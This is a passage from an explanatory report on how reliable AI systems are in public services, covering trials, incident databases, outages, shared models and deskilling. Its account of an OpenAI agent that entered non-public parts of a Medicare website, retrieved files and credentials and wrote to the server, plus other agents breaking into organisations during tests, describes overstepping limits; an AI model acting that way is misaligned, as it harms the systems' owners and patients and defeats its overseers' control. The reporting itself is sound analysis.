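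Penda was also an unusually well-organised trial site. Years earlier, it had introduced simple rule-based computer reminders along with other improvements, and within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. Clinics without such a system may have more to gain from AI. But they could also start with the simple reminders, so a study there should compare AI Consult with both the reminders and ordinary care.

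By the time an evaluation is published, the model it tested has often changed. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that Agweyu and colleagues finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and that their results appeared on 26 June 2026. The researchers describe their findings as a benchmark for that moment, since newer models are likely to perform better. The delay was longer for Redbox, an AI assistant that staff at the Department for Business and Trade tried between December 2024 and March 2025. The department's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) was published on 28 September 2026, about 18 months after the trial ended.

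A better model may give better advice, but staff still have to read it and act on it, so an old trial can still show how staff use advice after its results for the model are out of date. Running a new model silently, as Penda did with AI Consult, could help test the model itself. A benefits office could send real questions to a new model for a few weeks without using the replies, and have staff mark them before it switches. That would measure only the replies, so to learn whether claimants are better off, the office would have to extend its random comparison of replies written with and without AI to what happened to the claimants afterwards.

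## Reports of failures in use

Few services run trials like the ones in Kenya, so most of what the public knows about AI failures comes from journalists, courts and official inquiries. These sources can explain how a particular failure happened and who it harmed, which an average error rate cannot. But they are a poor guide to how often systems fail, because they look for failures and nobody counts the uses that went well.

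### Unlawful advice from New York City's chatbot

In October 2023 New York City opened a chatbot for people who run a business or want to start one. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to answer from the city's web pages. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that some of its answers would lead businesses to break the law. According to those answers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. New York bans all three, with few exceptions.

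An owner who followed this advice would have risked a fine, but it would have mostly harmed people who never saw the conversation, such as a waiter who lost part of his tips or a family looking for a flat. The Markup's tests did not measure how many owners acted on the advice.

A lawyer could have caught the errors before launch by comparing a sample of answers with the law. The city relied on a general warning that answers might be wrong. After The Markup's report, the city strengthened the warning and kept the chatbot online. Eric Adams, then the mayor, accepted that some answers were wrong and said the city would fix them. In January 2026, 22 months after the report, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot unusable and said he would close it to save money.

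### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of similar cases, which had more than 500 entries by November 2025 and has kept growing. He told reporters in 2025 that the pace had risen from about two new cases a week to two or three a day.

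Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material an AI system made up. If the other side never looks up an invented case, or the parties settle before anyone notices, there is no ruling and so no entry.

Two English cases that the High Court considered together in June 2025 show different ways this reliance can arise. In one, a homeless man was suing the London borough of Haringey over housing, and his barrister cited five cases that do not exist. The council's lawyers could not find them. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs, and took £7,000 off the costs the man's side could recover. The barrister denied using AI to write the document, and the court never established where the cases came from. In the other, a man suing a bank did his own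 legal research with the help of AI tools, and his solicitor used it without checking it. Of the 45 cases cited in his claim, 18 did not exist.

In both cases the lawyers did not check the authorities they cited. This hurt the lawyers themselves and wasted the time of opponents and courts, who had to search for cases that did not exist. The High Court warned that lawyers who fail to make these checks risk referral to their regulator or contempt proceedings, and said that guidance alone was not enough. The growth in Charlotin's count suggests that penalties have not stopped the problem. But far more people now use AI to prepare court papers, so the count cannot be used to tell whether the average filing has become more or less reliable.

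### Fabricated references in a report on benefit penalties

Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. The department published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book she had never written. He then found other references to works that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the case as incident 1193 on its *government of australia* page.

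Deloitte relied on a model for part of the taxpayer-funded work, the department relied on Deloitte, and readers relied on the department. Neither organisation looked up the references before publication, and an unpaid outsider later checked the work. In October 2025 the department posted a corrected version disclosing that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

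The department said that the review's findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be right, because Deloitte's consultants had also examined the penalty system itself. Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations based on such a method. His objection has some force, since a reader of the original could not tell which conclusions depended on the missing sources. The possible harm also went beyond the refunded money, because the system under review can stop a jobseeker's payments and a mistaken conclusion about it could have harmed jobseekers.

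*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "legitimacy laundering" for something similar in systems that search documents before they answer. The documents lend authority to a conclusion even when the cited passages do not support it. In the Deloitte case, somebody noticed the problem because some of the documents did not exist. If the model had cited real papers that did not support the report's claims, the report might still be on the department's website unchanged.

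### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, as part of internal training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent was supposed to use published statistics, but it also retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

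In the other three cases, somebody relied on what a model had written. In this case, OpenAI relied on a model to stay within published material, even though the model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, relied on the website's defences, and patients had no say in either decision.

The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the delays.

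| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the website |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in the website |
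| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials know |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia about the breach, including 29 after it had recorded the incident. Services Australia had not noticed the breach on its own. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

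The email was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public account said that the model had retrieved some. In both accounts, OpenAI said it had found no sign of access to individual patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded. It promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local task force.

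#### The official response

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports plans for an AI safety regulator and for changes to the criminal law. One possible new offence would cover a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends only that officials consider a duty to report incidents, and sets no start date.

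The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach completely unacceptable but its direct implications minor. The Australian Federal Police had not opened a criminal investigation and had received no formal report of a crime. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the review had found really good protections in place. Outsiders cannot check this because the government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings. The review was also not independent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the prime minister's department ran it with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose website the agent had entered.

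#### Incidents during other laboratory tests

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it was investigating another one. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's technical report says that OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause four days later. OpenAI then searched its earlier training and evaluation runs, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI publicly discussed another episode only after Reuters had written about it, and that OpenAI said the industry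 had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour.

### How incident databases collect cases

New York City, the employment department and Services Australia all learned of these failures from outsiders. AI incident databases also depend on outsiders, because they draw mainly on published news.

The AI Incident Database invites people to submit reports, mostly press articles. Its editors group the articles about one event under a single numbered incident. One entry concerns a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who used ChatGPT to draft a report for a court. It includes stories from iTnews, The Mandarin and the *Guardian*, which describe how the worker's department then had to block its staff from using such tools. The editors do not run their own investigations, and their titles often include words such as "reportedly" and "purportedly".

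The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects incidents from news media around the world and updates almost in real time. It also includes hazards, events that could have led to harm but did not. Another collection, AIAAIC, has more than 2,000 incidents, with a particular focus on people harmed by systems they never used. *When AI Fails, What Works* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combines material from the OECD, AIAAIC and a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology into a set of 9,705 articles. It warns that these sources define harm, risk and incident differently, so adding up their totals would count different kinds of things together. Several articles in the set may also describe the same event.

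The Medicare breach is number 1707 in the AI Incident Database, so the editors had opened roughly 1,700 entries by the autumn of 2026. Its number is 514 higher than that of the Deloitte report, which made the news about a year earlier. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024.

The number of incidents depends on how editors group events. OpenAI's public account covers four Australian organisations whose data its models reached or tried to reach, while the database entry covers only the Medicare website. Counting every organisation OpenAI notified would give more than 100 incidents from the same review.

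The entries also cover much more than unreliable answers. Incident 1275, for example, is a phishing campaign in which criminals allegedly used AI to impersonate Australian welfare agencies. The harm is serious, but it is not evidence of whether a claimant should believe a benefits chatbot.

### Why totals do not give a failure rate

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

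recorded incidents = number of uses × failures per use × share of failures that someone records

Databases supply only the number of recorded incidents, which can't show on its own whether failures per use have risen or fallen. Suppose recorded incidents double in a year while use triples. If the share of failures recorded stays the same, failures per use have fallen by a third (2 ÷ 3 is about 0.67). If journalists have lost interest and the share recorded has halved, failures per use have risen by a third (0.67 ÷ 0.5 is about 1.33). If the share has doubled, failures per use have fallen by two-thirds.

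Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. In the six countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34%, so recorded incidents per weekly user fell by about 18%. Daily use rose faster, from 7% to 16%, so incidents per daily user fell by about 32%. Neither figure estimates how reliability changed, because the incidents come from all over the world and include scams, and the survey does not measure how many questions each person asks or how serious they are.

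#### Errors that nobody records

Recorded incidents are a tiny fraction of all errors. In July 2025 OpenAI said that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. The AI Incident Database's total for that year averages about one incident a day for all AI systems together. The resulting ratio, less than one incident per 2.5 billion messages, is far too low to be a plausible failure rate, since journalists in the EBU and BBC audit found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers to news questions. If only 1% of ChatGPT's replies were seriously wrong, that would be more than 25 million a day.

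Press attention largely determines which errors get recorded. The benefits office's chatbot gives 48 wrong replies a week, or about 2,500 a year. Most of them would cost a claimant €50 or €500, which is a serious loss for her but too small to make the news. If a reporter tests the chatbot and publishes the result, the office goes from no recorded incidents to one, although its error rate has not changed. Editors also favour dramatic or new kinds of failure. An agent that hacks a government makes the front page, as did the first lawyer to cite an invented case, but few newspapers would report the five-hundredth lawyer to do so.

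Kasneci and Kasneci argue that many of the most consequential failures are quiet ones. These failures look like ordinary work and may arise from several parts of a service at once, so no single output seems wrong. They can build up over months and weaken people's ability to catch mistakes. The paper is a perspective piece, and they do not estimate how common such failures are. Still, because failures can go unnoticed in this way, an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

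They also describe "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. Like the radiologists who followed bad suggestions after ten good ones, people may rely on a system a little more after each satisfactory answer, and serious failures may be too rare to correct this.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing from two databases by comparing them. Suppose database A has 200 incidents, database B has 300, and 60 appear in both. A then contains 20% of B's incidents. If A also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is 1,000. The method assumes that incidents enter the two databases independently, but the main collections all depend on news media. An error that no journalist hears about is missing from both, so the estimate would be too low by an unknown amount.

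### Two readings of the record

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued in its 2025 report that companies and governments consistently use AI in ways that make ordinary people's lives worse. It drew on examples from education, farming, immigration, health care and government services. It argued that institutions adopt AI under pressure to cut costs, that the benefits go mostly to companies, and that the people affected often have no choice about the system and no good way to challenge it. It also judged that there was strong evidence of harm but little evidence of benefit.

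New York's chatbot and the Medicare breach fit this account well. The waiter whose employer asked the city's chatbot about tips had not agreed to rely on it, and Australian patients had not agreed to let OpenAI's agents access a health website. Invented court citations fit less well, because many of the people who submitted them chose to use a chatbot and bore the consequences themselves.

Some of AI Now's evidence is old or covers other kinds of technology. It supports its claim that AI systems often fail at basic tasks with a paper from June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It also covers hiring software and other tools that may have little in common with language models. AI Now accepts that AI has improved cancer screening but adds that the most successful medical tools are not language models. The Kenyan trials, which came later, partly support each side because they found fewer recorded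 errors but no clear improvement in patients' health.

People who defend wider use of AI see few harms in this record relative to the enormous number of uses. They can point out that Deloitte corrected its report, judges caught the invented cases and nobody's medical records are known to have leaked from the Medicare website. Human consultants, lawyers and officials also make mistakes, most of which never enter a database. AI can also help find faults. Information Age reported that in October 2026 the Australian government took down and patched several websites after security researchers used AI to find weaknesses in a programming language.

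As already described, the claim that harms are rare is hard to check because nobody knows how many errors go unrecorded. The claim that errors get fixed is easier to examine. New York's chatbot was still online 22 months after The Markup's report, and Deloitte corrected its references only after an academic found the errors. Popchanovska and colleagues extracted explicit responses from 6,893 of their 9,705 articles, or 71%. Some of the other articles may have appeared before anyone had time to respond. Not every response is a repair, and one of the categories the researchers had to add to an existing list of safety measures was "Avoidance & Denial". Errors can only be fixed if somebody finds them, so published cases make repair look more common than it is.

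Even when both sides agree on a measurement, they can disagree about what it means. AI Now says that Whisper, an OpenAI speech-to-text program that some doctors use in consultations, often invents passages during silences. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases in about 1% of the short recordings they tested, and judged roughly four in ten of those inventions harmful, for instance because they added violence or a false association. A defender could fairly call 1% low, but at that rate a hospital that transcribed 100,000 such recordings would get about 1,000 with invented phrases, around 400 of them harmful.

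Critics and defenders disagree partly because critics look at the total number of incidents and defenders look at the rate per use. If incidents double while use triples, the public suffers twice as much harm even though each use is safer. Which figure matters depends on the decision, though neither shows who is harmed. A claimant deciding whether to believe one reply should care about the rate for questions like hers, while a government deciding how many people to employ on appeals should care about the total.

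### Evidence that could settle the dispute

To compare the two readings, researchers would need to start from uses instead of failures. Developers and the offices that use their models would have to release the number of requests of each kind. Independent experts would check a random sample of the replies for errors and find out what happened to the people who received the wrong ones. They would record how long each error lasted, who found it, who lost money and whether anyone repaid them. They would collect the same information for replies that staff wrote without AI. Mandatory incident reporting would add to the count of failures but not supply the number of uses.

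The result could favour the critics even if the chatbot made fewer mistakes. Suppose auditors follow up 2,000 replies from the chatbot and 2,000 from staff, and find 96 errors by the chatbot and 140 by staff, the same rates as in the earlier comparison. Claimants who dealt with staff could phone the person who had signed the letter, and only six of the staff's errors were never corrected, compared with 12 of the chatbot's. The chatbot would have made about a third fewer errors but left twice as many people with a permanent loss. If instead six of the chatbot's errors and 12 of the staff's were never corrected, the defenders would be right about this office on both total and lasting errors.

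Chance could easily produce the difference between six and 12, so these counts are too small to decide the matter. To be likely to detect a true difference between 0.3% and 0.6%, the auditors would have to follow up about 8,000 replies of each kind. They would also need to sample enough claimants who write in a second language, or who have no savings, to see whether the lasting errors mainly affect these groups.

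Nobody currently has all of this information. OpenAI and other developers can count requests but rarely learn what a user did next. The benefits office knows only which claimants complained.

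## Many services depending on a few models

Even a complete count of failures per use would not show whether services fail at the same time. Suppose 100 benefits offices each lose their chatbot for 44 hours a year. If they lose it at different times, a claimant whose office chatbot is offline can ask a charity's chatbot, and offices can lend each other staff. If the offices and the charity all depend on one model and lose it together, the charity's chatbot can't help and no office has staff to spare. Each office's record is the same in both cases, so an office can't tell from its own figures which case it is in.

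The same applies to wrong answers. Every office's error rate can fall while more claimants get the same wrong answer wherever they ask.

### Published uptime

Developers publish their uptime, the percentage of time that a service works. Most offices would reach a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI (2026) gives separate figures for its API and ChatGPT. Anthropic's status page showed higher uptime for its API in the 90 days to 26 August (Anthropic, 2026) than in the 90 days to 10 June (Anthropic, 2026).

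| Service | Period | Uptime | Downtime in a year at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's API | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 8 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 73 hours |
| Claude website | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 103 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 47 hours |
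| Claude website | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 56 hours |

For comparison, the US Energy Information Administration calculated that the average American electricity customer lost power for about five and a half hours in 2022.

The table is a poor guide to which company is more reliable, because the periods differ and each company calculates its own figures. OpenAI's figures also end before its outages in summer 2026. On 25 July 2026, its API, ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex failed together. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* describes this as the company's fourth disruption in four days. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* reports further problems on 30 November and 1 December.

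An average can also differ from what an individual customer experiences, as OpenAI acknowledges. If 75% of requests succeed during a fault, every office may be losing a quarter of its requests, or a quarter of offices may be losing all of theirs.

### Three outages

On 10 June 2025, a daily update to the operating system on OpenAI's servers restarted the program that manages their network connections. According to OpenAI, the restart conflicted with its own networking software and cut the affected servers off from the network. API availability fell to 75%. OpenAI had no emergency tool for quickly restoring the connections, so its engineers had to reinstall software on many servers. International Business Times reports that the outage lasted more than 10 hours and also affected Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

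On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but these three rarely fail together. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the companies' explanations. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, blamed its computing centre in Memphis, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that affected Claude's website, API and coding tool until 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI said a routing error had kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex from 7:43 to 8:17.

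These outages may have had a common cause. Anthropic has agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" for the fault there. But Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) says it is unclear which partners the company meant, and nobody has publicly confirmed a link. ITPro reports that users on X suggested people locked out of Grok and Claude had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI mentioned a routing error, which counts against this explanation, at least for the first disruption that morning.

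Anthropic (2026) recorded two disruptions on 13 November 2026, each lasting about two hours or more. During the second, some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late and others never ran. An office may not notice that an agent has skipped its overnight check of expiring claims, though it would notice if a chatbot stopped replying. A separate fault at Microsoft 365 prevented many users from searching their mail and calendars through Claude for almost 25 hours, even when the model itself was working.

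### Adding a second supplier

An office could pay for a second supplier and switch to it whenever the first fails. A supplier with 99.5% uptime is down for about 44 hours a year. If two such suppliers fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, or about 13 minutes.

Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cause that stops both. This shared downtime is 0.05% of the year, or 4.4 hours. The remaining 0.45% overlaps by chance for about 11 minutes, so the office has no model for about 4.6 hours a year. That is about 21 times the 13 minutes expected if the suppliers failed independently. Adding a third independent supplier would cut those 13 minutes to about 4 seconds. But if the shared cause also stops the third supplier, the office still has no model for at least 4.4 hours a year.

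Nobody has published how much of their downtime suppliers share, though the September outage suggests they share some. If ChatGPT and the Claude website failed independently at the latest rates in the table, they would be down together for about 3 minutes a year. If Claude was failing throughout ChatGPT's 34-minute disruption, the overlap that morning equalled about 11 years' worth at that rate. It could still be a coincidence, because ChatGPT's uptime may have fallen since March and both services may fail more often in American working hours, when demand is high.

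Customers who switch away from a failed supplier can also spread the failure by overloading the one they switch to. Suppose two suppliers each serve 100 offices and can each handle 130. If the first fails and half of its customers switch, the second receives requests from 150 offices and has to slow down or turn some away. Switching would have worked if no more than 30 offices had done it.

### Suspended and retired models

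Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

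Few essential services can have depended on a three-day-old model, and other Claude models stayed available. The episode is therefore better evidence of how suddenly access can end than of how much harm this does. The reason for the suspension had nothing to do with most users' work. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same weaknesses. A benefits office in Europe whose chatbot ran on the suspended model would still have lost it over a dispute that didn't involve the office.

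Anthropic's uptime figures do not seem to count the suspension. It lasted almost 19 days, all within the 90 days to 26 August, but an API uptime of 99.46% allows for less than 12 hours of downtime in that period. An office deciding whether to depend on a particular model therefore needs to consider more than uptime.

Developers more often withdraw models because they have newer ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT on the same day, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints. Business customers usually get more warning. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. If the benefits office tested a replacement on all 1,000 of its weekly questions for those 60 days and found no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 2,900. That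 would not be enough to show that the replacement met the earlier target of 1 in 10,000.

### Unannounced changes in quality

A model can get worse without going offline or changing its name. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up to handle much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised the share. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

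A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code. The third was in a shortcut that a model used to find the most probable next word. Under certain conditions it could return completely wrong results, so the same request could work once and fail the next time.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company began to fix the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared, and finished on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), customers learned on 12 September that the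 company had found the causes.

The damage was uneven, so two offices using the same model in the same week could have had very different results. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's coding tool in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their next messages tended to go there too. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud were misrouted, and fewer than 1 in 250,000 of those made through Google's. Anthropic says it does not usually publish this much technical detail, so a lack of similar accounts from other developers does not mean such faults are rare.

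### What a dependent service can detect

An office usually notices an outage at once because its requests return errors, and it can notice a stricter filter if refusals rise. Fable 5 returned in July with a filter that blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. An office that tested only Fable 5 would then have some of its work done by a model it had not tested.

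A small fall in accuracy is much harder to detect. A chatbot might normally get 5% of questions wrong, but 30% when a request reaches the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests reach the wrong server, the overall error rate rises only to 5.2%, and the office would have to mark more than 90,000 replies to have a good chance of noticing. If 16% do, the error rate rises to 9%, and about 280 replies would probably be enough.

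The office can do better by asking the chatbot the same questions every morning. If it has answered a question correctly for months and then gets it wrong, staff can investigate even though the average has hardly moved. In 2025, this test could still have missed the problem. Anthropic's system tended to keep a user on the same server, so the test could have run entirely on healthy servers while claimants' conversations ran on faulty ones. Spreading the test questions among ordinary requests would reduce that risk.

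The office should not depend on the developer's announcements either. On 14 August 2026, some users could not open Anthropic's status page because of a problem with its security certificate. The office should also record which model and documents produced each reply, so that it knows which claimants to contact if a developer later admits to a fault.

### The monoculture argument

When farmers all plant the same variety of a crop, one disease can destroy every harvest. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if nothing goes wrong. In their mathematical model, two employers rank the same applicants. One employer hires its first choice, and then the other hires the remaining applicant it ranks highest. Each can use its own human recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter.

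Under some conditions, two employers each do better by using the same hiring algorithm, whatever the other does, yet together they hire worse people than if both had kept their recruiters. The loss comes from the second hire. The second employer gets the algorithm's second choice, which reflects the same misjudgements as the first, while a recruiter might have recognised a strong applicant whom the algorithm ranked near the bottom. This happens only when the algorithm is just somewhat better than the recruiters, since a perfect algorithm would pick the two best applicants. The result applies most directly to employers and lenders, who choose among the same people, and less directly to benefits offices, which do not compete for claimants.

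In *Picking on the Same Person*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) compared how often such systems all fail the same person they judge with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. In the earlier example, three services failing independently would all fail 1 person in 8,000. If all three actually failed 1 person in 400, the overlap would be 20 times as large as expected. In the experiments, systems that shared training data consistently had more overlap. The results for systems built on a shared foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

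Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) later examined commercial systems for text, images and speech in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They found that some people got a wrong result from every system. When a system improved, it mostly helped people whom at least one competitor already served correctly. People whom every system failed usually gained nothing, even though each company could truthfully report higher accuracy.

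A shared model has advantages too. If the developer corrects an outdated earnings limit, every office gets the correction, whereas 100 offices with separate mistakes would each have to find and fix their own. A shared error also affects more people, so somebody is more likely to notice it. Whether these advantages outweigh the harm depends on how quickly the developer corrects the error.

### How often models make the same mistake

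Services that use different models can also share errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were correlated across models, closely enough to sort the models into families by their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models using two public sets of test results and a task in which models screened job applications. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-option questions, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

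Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. But the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. An office that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence than one that buys a good model and a mediocre one. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

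Part of the agreement may come from the tests themselves. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and better models may prefer those. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test, contain an error. If the key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer will seem to make the same mistake. Faulty questions account for a larger share of accurate models' apparent errors because those models make few real ones. Multiple-choice tests also don't capture the ways two long replies about housing support could be wrong, so the 60% figure may not apply to a benefits office.

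### One model checking another

Suppose an office's chatbot gets 50 of every 1,000 replies wrong, and a second model checks every reply. If the second model's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's and it misses 5% of the errors, two or three wrong replies remain. If it misses 60% of the errors because it tends to make the same mistakes as the chatbot, 30 remain.

Kim and colleagues took questions that both models got wrong and found that the answers matched 60% of the time. The office needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. That miss rate is also 60% in this example, but the study did not measure it.

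Matching answers do matter if the office has both models answer separately and sends every disagreement to a caseworker. Suppose the second model is wrong on 60% of the questions the first got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Then 5% × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.8% of replies are wrong but never reach a caseworker, because the models agree. That is lower than the 3% that remain when the second model approves or rejects finished replies, although caseworkers would have to settle the disagreements correctly. They would also have to handle cases where only the second model was wrong.

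The office could measure how often other models make the same errors in its own work. The benefits chatbot makes 48 errors a week, so if staff checked every reply for a month, they would find almost 200. They could then give the questions it got wrong to each possible second model and choose the one that answers the most correctly, which might not be the model with the best overall score.

### Staff as a fallback

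When no model is available, people have to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explains why this is difficult. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. Operators spend most of their time watching a system that works, which people do badly for long periods, and their skills fade without practice. When the system fails, they need more skill because the situation is unusual.

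Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they used to run it by hand. Their successors will not have that experience. A benefits office could therefore pass a test of its fallback in the chatbot's first year and do much worse five years later, after the caseworkers who remember the rules have retired.

#### Evidence on loss of skill

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is the most often cited study of skill loss among doctors. It covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed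 more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was not a randomized trial, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The extra work might have tired doctors and led them to miss more. After the change, doctors who had the system's help found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, below the earlier 28.4%, though chance could explain that gap. Loss of skill should mainly show when doctors work without help, so a lower rate with help as well could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

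Randomized experiments give clearer evidence about learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others scored 67%.

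These experiments show that people may fail to learn a skill, which is different from losing one they already have. The immediate risk for the benefits office is therefore that new caseworkers will never learn the earnings rules if the chatbot always drafts the answer.

#### How much fallback an office needs

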